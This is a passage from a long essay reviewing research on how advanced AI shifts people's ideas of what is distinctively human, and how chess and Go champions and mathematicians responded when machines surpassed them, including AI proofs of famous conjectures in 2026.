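| | Robots' agency is not like ours | 4.84 | 6.16 |

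In each experiment, people who had read about more humanlike robots gave lower ratings for agency but about the same ratings for experience. Even the lowest average agency rating was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so every group still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to distinctiveness threat. In the second experiment, they asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "robots blur the boundary between humans and machines". Readers of the high-agency text agreed more, averaging 5.10 out of 7 against 4.09. But the researchers estimated that this sense of threat accounted for only 0.08 points of the 0.42-point fall in agency ratings, or about a fifth.

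The third experiment was meant to show that the threat causes the fall. Half the participants read that robots have humanlike agency, and the other half read that they don't. The experiment raised the sense of threat by 1.64 points but lowered the agency ratings by only 0.21. Participants could also have changed their answers because they believed the text, without feeling threatened.

### Why the results differ

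The two teams seem to disagree about whether people devalue the abilities that machines acquire, but much of the disagreement may come from how they worded their questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Answers to the second question can change because people's views of either humans or robots change.

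Suppose someone rates how essential planning is as 6 out of 7 for humans and 3 out of 7 for robots. If their answer on the comparative scale is the midpoint of 4 plus half the difference between these ratings, it will be 5.5. An article about capable robots then persuades them to raise the robot rating to 4. Their comparative answer falls to 5, even though they consider planning as essential for humans as before.

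On the same assumptions, a rise of only 1.1 points on the robot side would explain the 0.55-point fall between the low-agency and high-agency groups in the first experiment. A rise of that size is plausible, since the high-agency readers credited robots with 2.12 points more agency than the low-agency readers did. Xu and colleagues could therefore have obtained all their results even if nobody's view of humans had changed.

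Xu and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They suggest that earlier studies asked about abilities people have long thought machines share, such as computation and detecting sounds, so their importance to being human could hardly fall further. This explanation fits some of the items on Santoro and Monin's list, but not language, logic or communication. Xu and colleagues themselves count communication as an agency ability.

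Xu and colleagues have a better explanation for why they found no AI Effect. Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had read about trees. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, both groups read about robots, so both may already have been thinking about how humans differ from machines. Participants' ratings for experience were also above 6 out of 7, which left little room for a rise.

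The participants also differed. Xu and colleagues recruited only in China and acknowledge that people in more individualist cultures might respond differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people in several countries both questions and having each person read about AI, simple robots or trees.

### Dancing robots and factory workers

Santoro, Monin and the Chinese researchers asked which traits matter for being human. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) instead examined how fully human people seem after an encounter with a humanlike machine. They drew on research on social judgement. People who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal tend to trust politicians in general less, because the example lowers their view of the whole group, an effect psychologists call assimilation. An extreme example can have the opposite effect, called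 contrast, as when people judge themselves less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine with emotional skills might seem human enough to count as an example of a human. Because people still think such a machine has less of a mind than a person does, Kim and McGill expected it to lower people's view of other people. They tested this in five main studies and published their plans for all five in advance.

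In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, which involved running and jumping over obstacles. Both groups then read the same description of Atlas as a search-and-rescue robot. Those who had seen it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands, though the difference for wristbands alone could easily have been due to chance. The two groups had equally favourable attitudes to people in general, so watching the dance didn't make people dislike humanity.

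The second study, with 451 people, used the dance and the parkour again, but the researchers told half the participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. All participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about people in general, such as that they are mechanical and cold, or lack self-restraint. With the ordinary robot, participants who watched the dance saw people as less human than those who watched the parkour did. This difference reversed among participants who were told about the extra vision.

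Two later studies included choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article saying either that AI had become remarkably good at understanding emotions or that it remained poor at this. They rated how human an average person is, from 0 for an object without intelligence to 100 for a mature human. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to have a chance of winning an Amazon or a Costco gift card. In the other, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and decided whether to donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human staff.

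| Measure | AI with emotional skills | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Seeing people as less human, ordinary robot (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Seeing people as less human, X-ray robot (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| How human an average person is (0 to 100) | 78 | 83 |
| Chose the Amazon card | 65% | 52% |
| How human a customer service worker is (0 to 100) | 84 | 88 |
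| Gave the bonus to staff | 37% | 50% |

In the remaining study, 651 people read about a therapy program that responded to emotions, a program that made sophisticated medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarised survey answers. Only the therapy program led people to rate humans as less human. The diagnostic program led people to see more agency in AI but no more capacity for experience, and their ratings of humans were about the same as with the simple program. Appearing to have feelings seems to make a machine count as human in a way that intelligence doesn't. The diagnostic result fits Santoro and Monin's finding that logic in machines doesn't make it seem less important in people.

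The gift card and donation results are more persuasive than ratings because they involved real money, but both have other possible explanations. Amazon is a technology company, so an enthusiastic article about AI may have made its card more attractive for reasons unrelated to its workers. In the donation study, the comparison text mentioned that customers might be transferred to a human operator, which may have encouraged donations by reminding readers that these workers existed.

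The effects are also small, and the true ones may be smaller. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. In six of the nine main comparisons across the five studies, it falls between 0.01 and 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. If each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of the significant results should fall in that range. The reversal with the X-ray robot is statistically much stronger and is the hardest result to explain as a general loss of respect for people caused by superior machines. It would be the best result for another team to try to repeat.

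### Robots and divisions between people

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) argue that robots make all humans look more alike by comparison. They report six studies with more than 3,000 participants. People who thought about a growing robot workforce showed less prejudice towards other races and religions, and were more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, they also divided pay more equally between their own group and others. Jackson and colleagues attribute these effects to "panhumanism", a sense of belonging to one human group.

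In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, published the same year, however, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who were more worried about automation tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants. Social identity theory allows for both results. Robots can be outsiders that make other humans seem like members of one's own group, but they can also make jobs scarcer and so increase rivalry between human groups. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people are thinking about how robots differ from humans or about whose jobs robots will take.

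Jackson and colleagues' finding is also compatible with Kim and McGill's, because someone could come to see all people as both more alike and slightly more like machines.

### Do people think they think like language models?

The people in Kim and McGill's experiments changed their ratings of humans, but not necessarily their view of how the mind works. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that people may also come to hold "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model", which he calls LLMorphism. People usually treat fluent language as a sign of a human mind. Now that machines produce it too, Capraro thinks some people may conclude that human minds must work like the machines.

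Capraro proposes two ways the belief could spread. One is analogy, since people who notice that two things produce similar results often assume that they work similarly. The other is vocabulary. People have described the mind in terms of hydraulics, machinery and computers when those technologies were prominent, and they can now use AI terms such as "hallucination", "training data" and "next-token prediction". Someone who says "I must have hallucinated that meeting" may only be joking, but Capraro thinks such terms can become a normal way to describe memory or creativity.

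He suggests several harmful consequences. Employers who regard workers as producers of text might find them easier to replace. A doctor might pay too much attention to what a patient says and too little to how ill the patient looks. People might also ask what inputs led to an action instead of whether the person had good reasons for it.

Capraro presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet on how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He proposes a questionnaire with separate questions about language, learning and creativity, self-knowledge, and the pursuit of truth. He doesn't know whether frequent users would score higher because they see more of the models, or lower because they learn how the models differ from people.

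The definition will make the questionnaire hard to write, because it includes the judgement that the belief is biased. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and he cites research in which models that predict the next word partly account for activity in the human brain. A neuroscientist who has studied this evidence and a user merely impressed by a chatbot might both agree that human speech is largely prediction, so researchers would have to ask for their reasons to tell them apart.

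The closest existing data give limited support at most. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions*, participants rated their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human these were, before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards they rated both traits as less unique to humans, but rated their own agency and experience higher. People who had come to see themselves as text predictors would more likely have lowered these self-ratings. Answering the same questions twice can also change ratings by itself.

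### How much of a mind people see in AI

All of these effects depend on what people already believe about machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, to each rate 13 of 26 entities, which included AI systems, animals, people, objects and organisations. Participants gave the AI systems fairly little agency. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, was rated highest of these, at about the level of a chicken. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

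Participants were more willing to hold machines responsible. They gave a self-driving Tesla about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee, measured by how wrong they thought it would be for the car to harm someone and how much blame it would deserve. So people can hold a machine responsible for what it does while crediting it with almost no inner life.

Other surveys have found very different views of the same chatbot. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. The results probably differ because the questions did. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking about self-control and about planning and working towards goals, and a chatbot that waits for instructions seems weak in both, even when it answers well.

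The two surveys agree more about feelings. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT lower for experience than everything except robots. But estimates of how many people think it has any experience vary greatly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. Ladak and colleagues cite another nationally representative survey in which 10 per cent believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20 per cent believed at least some existing AI was. These figures need not conflict, because someone who gives ChatGPT 5 out of 100 for experience has attributed some degree of it, but would probably say no if asked whether it is sentient.

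Teenagers are of particular interest because they are forming their idea of a person while using AI. Pan, Xu and Ward (2025), in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On scales from 0 to 10, the teenagers rated humans an average of 8.4 for agency and 8.7 for experience, and AI 4.6 and 2.7. The researchers used the difference between the human and AI ratings to measure how unique the teenagers thought humans were.

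The teenagers who used AI more saw a smaller difference between humans and AI. For each extra point on a five-point scale of use, the gap was 0.61 points narrower for agency and 0.79 points narrower for experience. Heavier users rated AI higher, but their ratings of humans were not significantly different.

Older teenagers did have a lower opinion of people. Ratings of human agency fell by 0.30 points for each year of age and ratings of human experience by 0.21, while ratings of AI stayed the same. Older teenagers didn't report using AI more, so their use of it doesn't explain the trend. Pan and colleagues suggest stress, a growing awareness of human limitations and the influence of wider society as possible explanations.

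The link with AI use also doesn't show that using AI changes anyone's mind. Teenagers who already think of AI as having feelings may enjoy using it more. The measure of use also includes activities such as unlocking a phone with one's face, which is unlikely to change anyone's view of what is human. Pan and colleagues found that the results fitted a model in which heavier users were more inclined to see human qualities in non-human things generally, including the wind, and this inclination accounted for the smaller gap. The inclination may have come before the AI use rather than from it.

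Newer research suggests that growing up with technology doesn't always lead people to see more of a mind in it. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared 1,530 US adults from four generations. They varied whether a simulated language model spoke aloud as well as in text, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, were consistently less inclined to see the model as humanlike across these variations. This doesn't contradict the survey of teenagers, because a generation can be sceptical on average while its heaviest users are less sceptical than their peers.

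The way companies and journalists present AI may also affect what kind of mind people attribute to it, but the evidence is mixed. Stone gave people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms and found no effect on the minds they attributed to ChatGPT. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does report an effect. Describing a product as a companion may give people a clearer idea of what it is for than a metaphor in the news does.

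### From a changed rating to a changed concept

People may answer differently a few minutes after reading an article without having changed their concept. Those who have just read about burglaries might rate locks as more essential to a house because locks are on their minds, while their concept of a house stays the same. Similarly, the AI Effect could mean that people have revised their idea of being human, or that reading about machines has temporarily brought love and humour to mind.

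Ratings of single words are a weak test of whether people have really come to define humanity by feelings more than by reason. Such a change should also affect how they treat particular cases, such as a person who reasons well but feels little. Kim and McGill's gift card and donation choices come closer to such a test, but participants made them in the same session as the reading. Xu and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour too, since people may say what they think sounds right about humanity.

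Pan and colleagues recommend randomly assigning people to different amounts of AI use or following the same people over time. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that little is known about whether prolonged AI use changes what people expect of other humans, which is the subject of its project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*.

Short experiments may also become worse at detecting change as AI spreads. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use language models every day still feel threatened by news of progress. Suppose a new team repeated the comparison between AI and trees and found no difference. People might have got used to AI and stopped reacting to it, or they might already have changed their idea of being human so much that one more article made no difference. In the second case, the people who read about trees would have changed too. The people who read about trees before ChatGPT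 provide a baseline for telling these explanations apart. If today's tree readers rated love, humour and personality as much more essential to being human than the earlier ones did, that would be better evidence of lasting change than another difference between two groups tested at the same time.

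## Reports from fields where machines overtook the experts

The participants in those experiments mostly read about machines or watched them on video. Champion players of chess and Go, and since 2026 research mathematicians, have had more direct experience, because machines surpassed them at the work they did best. They can judge that work better than most people, and they are the best witnesses to what the change meant to them. But losing to a machine gives no special insight into how it works, and experts often failed to see the loss coming. Before his match with AlphaGo, Lee Sedol predicted that he would lose at most one of the five games.

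### Champions who lost

Kasparov sensed a new kind of intelligence in Deep Blue in 1996, and after losing the rematch he hinted that a human player had secretly helped it. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he called Deep Blue "intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock hadn't made him feel any better. His first reaction is good evidence that a machine's chess could look like thought to the best player in the world. The moves hadn't changed in the twenty years since, and his later verdict rests on how the machine worked, which people can study without having played it.

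Lee Sedol's opinion of AlphaGo rose during the match. In the second game, the program made a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative. After his third defeat, he told reporters that the loss was his, not humankind's. But he retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the top player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

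Most professional Go players kept playing after programs overtook them, and they got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. Players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

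Because a program scored the moves, a player who had memorised a program's usual openings would score higher without understanding Go any better. The improvement is probably still real, since the programs that scored the moves beat every human player. It is harder to tell whether the players understood the game more deeply or just imitated the programs well, and the same doubt remains about the grandmasters in the study of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

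Machines have been beating the best chess players for much longer than the best Go players, and chess has survived. Chess.com announced in 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue's victory, that it had 100 million members. Spectators want to know which of two people will win, even if a machine could beat both. Lee had wanted something else from Go, so its survival was little comfort to him.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

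The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) argues that mathematicians can't protect their work the way Go players can. People can keep competing against each other at Go however strong the machines become, but mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved once a person or a machine has proved it.

Several of the best-known open problems in mathematics were solved within months. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October it released papers on 372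 more problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

To measure the change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the annual rate was now 16 times the earlier peak.

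A ranking by mentions measures fame, and AI companies have good reason to pursue famous problems. The October release covers a wider range. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major problems. The 372 published are about 9 per cent of that total. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or roughly 6 per cent of all the problems it attempted. That is still an extraordinary output. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that a machine that solves only 1 per cent of a thousand problems has produced ten good papers, and that ten a year would be a fantastic career.

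Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases, are a minority of the machines' results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In the October release they made up 21 per cent.

### Whether the machines were creative

Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, argued in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (September 2026) that the evidence is decisively against a special, non-mechanical human creativity. He expects AI soon to be as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive, or much more so. He quotes a colleague, Mohammad Ghomi, who has been thinking of a story by Rumi in which a poor man carries a jug of rainwater across the desert as a treasure for the caliph, then sees the Tigris flowing behind the palace.

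The best testimony for Baker's view comes from people who recognised their own ideas in the machine's work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release, Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in a few papers, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick and those papers to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer knows from experience how hard it is to see where the trick applies, and he had nothing to gain by praising the model.

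One could reply that the model only recombined what people had already written. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, predicted results of this kind before the summer. He calls the unused connections in the existing literature "the Overhang". A mathematician reads a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, whereas developers can train a model on nearly all of them. A problem in one field may need only an idea published decades ago in another.

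But Bessis doesn't belittle the machines for this. The idea he considered his one stroke of genius turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction he hadn't known about in another branch of mathematics. If finding such a connection isn't creative, neither was his own best work. He suspects that the usual notions of creativity and innovation are mistaken.

Bessis's essay also quotes a doubt that many people shared early in the year. The mathematician Daniel Litt wondered what models were missing, since a person with their knowledge and technique would be proving amazing theorems constantly and the models weren't. A few months later they were proving such theorems, which makes it less likely that they lacked some ingredient essential to solving problems.

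Bessis thought machines might become the best at solving problems long before they were any good at inventing concepts. Baker, too, stresses that mathematicians also find good definitions, build theories and connect subjects. These skills differ from problem solving, but it is unsafe to assume that machines will never acquire them, and Baker's own forecast about creativity gives him little reason to think so. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, warns in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, explain results or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". Sauer likewise thinks that mathematicians who defensively narrow their focus to whatever now seems human will have a diminishing role.

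### Machines talking to machines

Josephine Yu, another colleague of Baker's, objects that AI will take much of the human conversation out of mathematics, a loss that better machines would not fix. When she reads a paper, she marvels at the human brains that came up with its ideas, and when she does research, she feels in conversation with people across thousands of years. In a message that Baker quotes, she writes that this conversation will now consist mostly of "machines talking to machines". She compares AI mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band, which she wouldn't buy, though she understands that many people would.

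Yu's comparison would hold even if the songs were good. She accepts that one can regard a theorem as a theorem whoever proved it, and says only that machine proofs don't give her the same awe or joy. A better proof wouldn't refute that, but her reaction doesn't show that other mathematicians should feel the same.

*The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, in Scientific American, describes a group at an October 2024 workshop who agreed that it made no difference whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem. They just wanted to read the proof. Asked about the Riemann hypothesis, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that if an AI could prove it, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". People answering a hypothetical question may not know how they will feel when it happens, so the reactions of 2026 are better evidence of what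 mathematicians care about. But those are reactions to a shock, many written within days, and they may change.

Other mathematicians see the loss in the work itself. Dave Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes hours spent on examples and failed lemmas, and says this frustration is necessary for the feeling of illumination at the end. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot and waits an hour or two gets the result without the frustration or the illumination. Isabelle Gallagher (2026), in *Slow Maths*, compares the use of AI to doping. The comparison fits a contest of what people can do unaided much better than it fits a search for a cure, where nobody would refuse a drug that helped the researchers. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, blames her own profession for becoming too much like a contest, with its prizes, heroes and race to publish.

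Michael Harris, a number theorist writing in Boston Review before most of these results, worries more about who controls the work. He describes mathematics as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour, work that people do because they like it and whose product they don't hand over to an employer. He also calls it a gift economy because mathematicians share their results freely. In January, senior researchers in his department received an email offering $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model, work he considers a textbook case of alienated labour. He doesn't object to small projects in which mathematicians use machine learning for their own purposes, including one that ran on a laptop.

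Harris and Yu would therefore disagree about some cases. A publicly owned AI whose proofs and methods were open to everyone would answer much of Harris's objection, but Yu would still miss having a human mind behind the work. Barak accepts much more of the change than either. He rejects the mathematician Weinreich's proposal that departments should favour papers written without AI, because anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore discoveries made with it. He thinks people can keep up through abstraction, which already lets undergraduates learn quantum mechanics even though their brains are much the same as those of their cave-dwelling ancestors.

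In *What's not new*, Orr Shalit (2026) is less impressed by the crisis. He points out that even some celebrated theorems have mattered only to a handful of other mathematicians, and he had his own existential crisis about this decades ago. If he is right, mathematicians always faced the question of whether their work matters, and AI has taken away the reason some of them had for not thinking about it. But his point doesn't help a graduate student who has to find a job, and several reactions to the October release were mainly about young mathematicians.

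### Thurston's claim about understanding

Baker's own answer is that the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding. Barak, Harris and Bessis also value understanding. Harris and Bessis both quote William Thurston, who in 1982 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In 2010 an anxious student asked online what someone who wasn't a genius could contribute to mathematics. Thurston replied: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He doubted that even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered for what it states, and thought it mattered because people who tried to prove it developed new ideas.

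Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. In a 1994 essay he recalled proving theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began leaving the subject because they thought he was using up its open problems. He had added many theorems without passing on enough of the thinking behind them, and he later tried to work in a way that brought others along. Many mathematicians now fear that AI will do on a larger scale what Thurston did to the study of foliations.

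A proof can also be correct without giving anyone much understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that nobody could personally understand an argument partly hidden inside a computer. In early 2026 the company Math Inc. used AI to turn Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on the densest packing of spheres into about 200,000 lines of code that a computer could check. Bessis reports that the volunteers who maintain the main library of such proofs were dismayed, because the code contained no clear, general definitions they could reuse.

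Mathematicians appealed to understanding before machines overtook them, but the appeal can still look like a retreat. Bessis admits that it "sounds like an all-too-convenient excuse". In *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026), Kirwin Hampshire, an aspiring mathematician, asks whether the idea that people will still appreciate and explain the machines' proofs is just "a good cope", and points out that universities pay mathematicians to prove theorems. Bessis, who worked within that system, says that definitions earned no credit, explaining other people's work counted against a mathematician, and the best jobs went to those who proved the hardest theorems. G. H. Hardy, one of the leading British mathematicians of the last century, called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

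Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, nevertheless says that mathematicians have always valued human understanding, and that theorems were a proxy for it. This may be right about their private motives, but it conflicts with Bessis's account of what the profession rewarded. Proof has also not always had the status it has today. Barak notes that Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their methods secret, while people remember Euclid at least as much for organising known results as for discovering new ones.

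Mathematicians didn't invent Thurston's claim as an excuse after losing, though many took it up publicly only when they had a use for it. The claim is partly a choice about what mathematics is for, so it isn't quite a discovery. But mathematicians did discover that a proof can be produced without understanding more easily than they had supposed. A person could hardly ever solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. A machine's solution is weaker evidence. Deep Blue exposed the same failure of construct validity in chess.

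Bessis imagined a company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians protesting that nobody could read it. He thought they would look like sore losers by then, so he urged them to say what they valued before it happened. They could make their claim to value understanding more believable by acting on it now. If departments began to hire and promote people for explaining results, including results that machines had found, the profession would be giving something up for the sake of understanding.

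The mathematician Terence Tao gives a more practical reason to care. In a July lecture, described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he said that a proof has to be explained, accepted by other mathematicians and eventually worked into textbooks, because engineers and physicists learn from textbooks and not from the latest papers. Baker also quotes him as saying that solving a problem too early by AI alone can do net harm, because people learn so much from the attempt. Such harm doesn't always follow. Kontorovich says that about a week after the unit distance counterexample appeared, human mathematicians used its ideas to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

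Valuing understanding doesn't guarantee mathematicians a role, though. A machine might explain a proof better than mathematicians can, which would make Thurston's aim easier to achieve but leave fewer people paid to pursue it.

### Three claims about proving theorems

Many of these reactions do not separate the claims that proving theorems takes intelligence, that it takes human intelligence, and that it matters who does it. The mathematics of 2026 has different implications for each claim.

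A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the claim that proving theorems takes intelligence. One can keep the claim and credit the machine with some intelligence, or give up the claim, as Hofstadter did for chess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the second option more tempting by calling mathematics a closed system with rules, much like chess or Go. Bessis objects that mathematics has no opponent to beat, and that people are still working out its rules. Harris makes a related point about an argument he has often heard, that AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, and so AI will solve mathematics. The argument is invalid, because what is true of one game needn't be true of another. The results since then are direct evidence that AI can do a great deal of mathematics, but they don't make mathematics a game. They also came from many branches of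 the subject, sometimes with one idea applied to distant problems. Deep Blue was called unintelligent because it could only play chess, and that reason doesn't apply here.

The claim that mathematics takes human intelligence is now false if it means that only people can do mathematics. A weaker version is that the machines depend on people. Tao says that AI owes much of its success to centuries of definitions and textbooks, and Baker complains that news coverage of the Navier–Stokes result often left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who contributed key ideas. They deserve the credit. But human mathematicians also depend on textbooks and on one another's ideas, and their proofs are still considered their own. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the October collection, felt that an era had ended in which the ability to solve problems was "a distinguishing feature of being a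 mathematician". That ability can remain central to being a mathematician even if machines have it too.

Whether it matters who proves a theorem depends on what someone wants from the proof. An engineer who needs the result can take it from anyone. Yu wants to meet another mind, and Harris wants mathematicians to keep control of their work. Vakil says that the first time a model answers a question is a milestone and the seventh is far less interesting, but a student who answers it for the first time has learned how to think, even if a machine answered it years before.

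## Whether human standing rests on intelligence

Mathematicians who lost their lead at proving theorems asked what their own work was still for. A wider form of the worry concerns everyone, because people have so often given intelligence as the reason why humans have a special standing. "Standing" can mean a moral claim, such as the right not to be killed or owned, or a rank above other things. The worry can take the form of an argument:

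1. Humans have a special standing because they are intelligent.
2. Machines are now intelligent too.
3. So machines share that standing, or humans lose it, or it rested on something else all along.

If human standing depends on having a certain level of intelligence, machines that reached that level would share the standing without taking it from humans. If it depends on being the most intelligent, humans would lose it once machines surpassed them.

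The argument also works only if "intelligent" means the same thing in its first two steps. If it means being good at solving problems, the second step is hard to resist, given Chen and colleagues' case for it and the theorems that machines have proved since. But the first step then seems to imply that people who are better at solving problems matter more, which few would accept. If being intelligent also includes having feelings or caring about what is true, the first step is more plausible, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis no longer establishes the second.

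### A fourth blow to human vanity

People who think AI has displaced humans often compare it with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. The comparison draws on Sigmund Freud, who in 1917 described three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had placed humans among the animals, and Freud claimed to have shown that people are not masters of their own minds. He thought the third blow was probably the most wounding.

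Others have since added a fourth revolution. In 1967 the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people should stop believing in a sharp break between themselves and machines. No computer could then beat a strong chess player, so his case hardly depended on what machines could do. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Luciano Floridi attributed the fourth revolution to Turing. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, attribute it to AI itself, which they think displaces humans from the top of the scale of intelligence. They add that people needed long study to absorb the earlier revolutions but meet AI every day in translation and predictive text.

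Cambria and colleagues write that "dignity need not be grounded in cognitive supremacy" and propose to ground it partly in the capacity to interpret oneself and respond ethically to others. But they also imagine machines that outperform people at everything, including ethical deliberation, and ask what would then remain uniquely human. If dignity requires a capacity that only humans have, ethical deliberation may not be a secure basis for it, since machines could come to do it too, as they did with chess. If dignity doesn't require such a capacity, the question of what is uniquely human matters much less than they suggest.

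They regard two common reactions to AI as defensive: insisting that it is a mere tool, and imagining it as a rival with superhuman powers. Some people probably do react defensively, as the AI Effect suggests, but they can still be right. This is easy to forget when using Freud's scheme, because disagreement then counts as a symptom.

The history behind the comparison is also doubtful. Cambria and colleagues write that placing the Earth at the centre reinforced people's belief in divine favour. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas, has called this sort of account a cliché. In the older cosmology, heavy and corruptible matter sank to the centre, which is where Dante put Satan, while perfection belonged to the heavens. Galileo presented the Earth's motion as something of a promotion, since it meant the Earth was not where the universe's filth collects. Whether people saw the centre as an honour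 depended on what else they believed, and the same may be true of being the most intelligent thing on Earth.

### Klowden and Tao's four options

Klowden and Tao ask how people should respond if AI comes to match experts in every practical respect. People could treat their work as pure technique, with mathematicians only manipulating symbols by the rules and artists only filling clients' orders. It would make no difference whether a person or a machine did the work, but people would have no guidance on which questions are worth pursuing. Or people could conclude that machines will soon make human thought obsolete, and leave the thinking to machines. Klowden and Tao warn that humans might then lose even the ability to understand what the machines were doing.

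Another option is to give human intellect or creativity a special status that no machine could ever have, however well it performed. Klowden and Tao fear that this could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. Critics in theology used the phrase for the habit of crediting God with whatever science had not yet explained, which meant that God's role shrank with each discovery. In the same way, the set of abilities thought to be uniquely human might shrink as machines improve. Klowden and Tao prefer a fourth option, a middle course in which humans and machines work together, as chess players already do with their engines.

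One of their premises is now out of date. In March 2026 they wrote that deep mathematical conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI, and they placed machines that match experts in a "more distant future". AI began to settle such conjectures two months later. This strengthens their warning, because anyone who had said in March that solving deep conjectures is what distinguishes humans would have had to give up that claim by the summer.

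The warning applies only to lists of abilities, though. The claim that humans matter because they can suffer, or because God created them, doesn't depend on what machines can't do, so AI's progress in mathematics doesn't weaken it.

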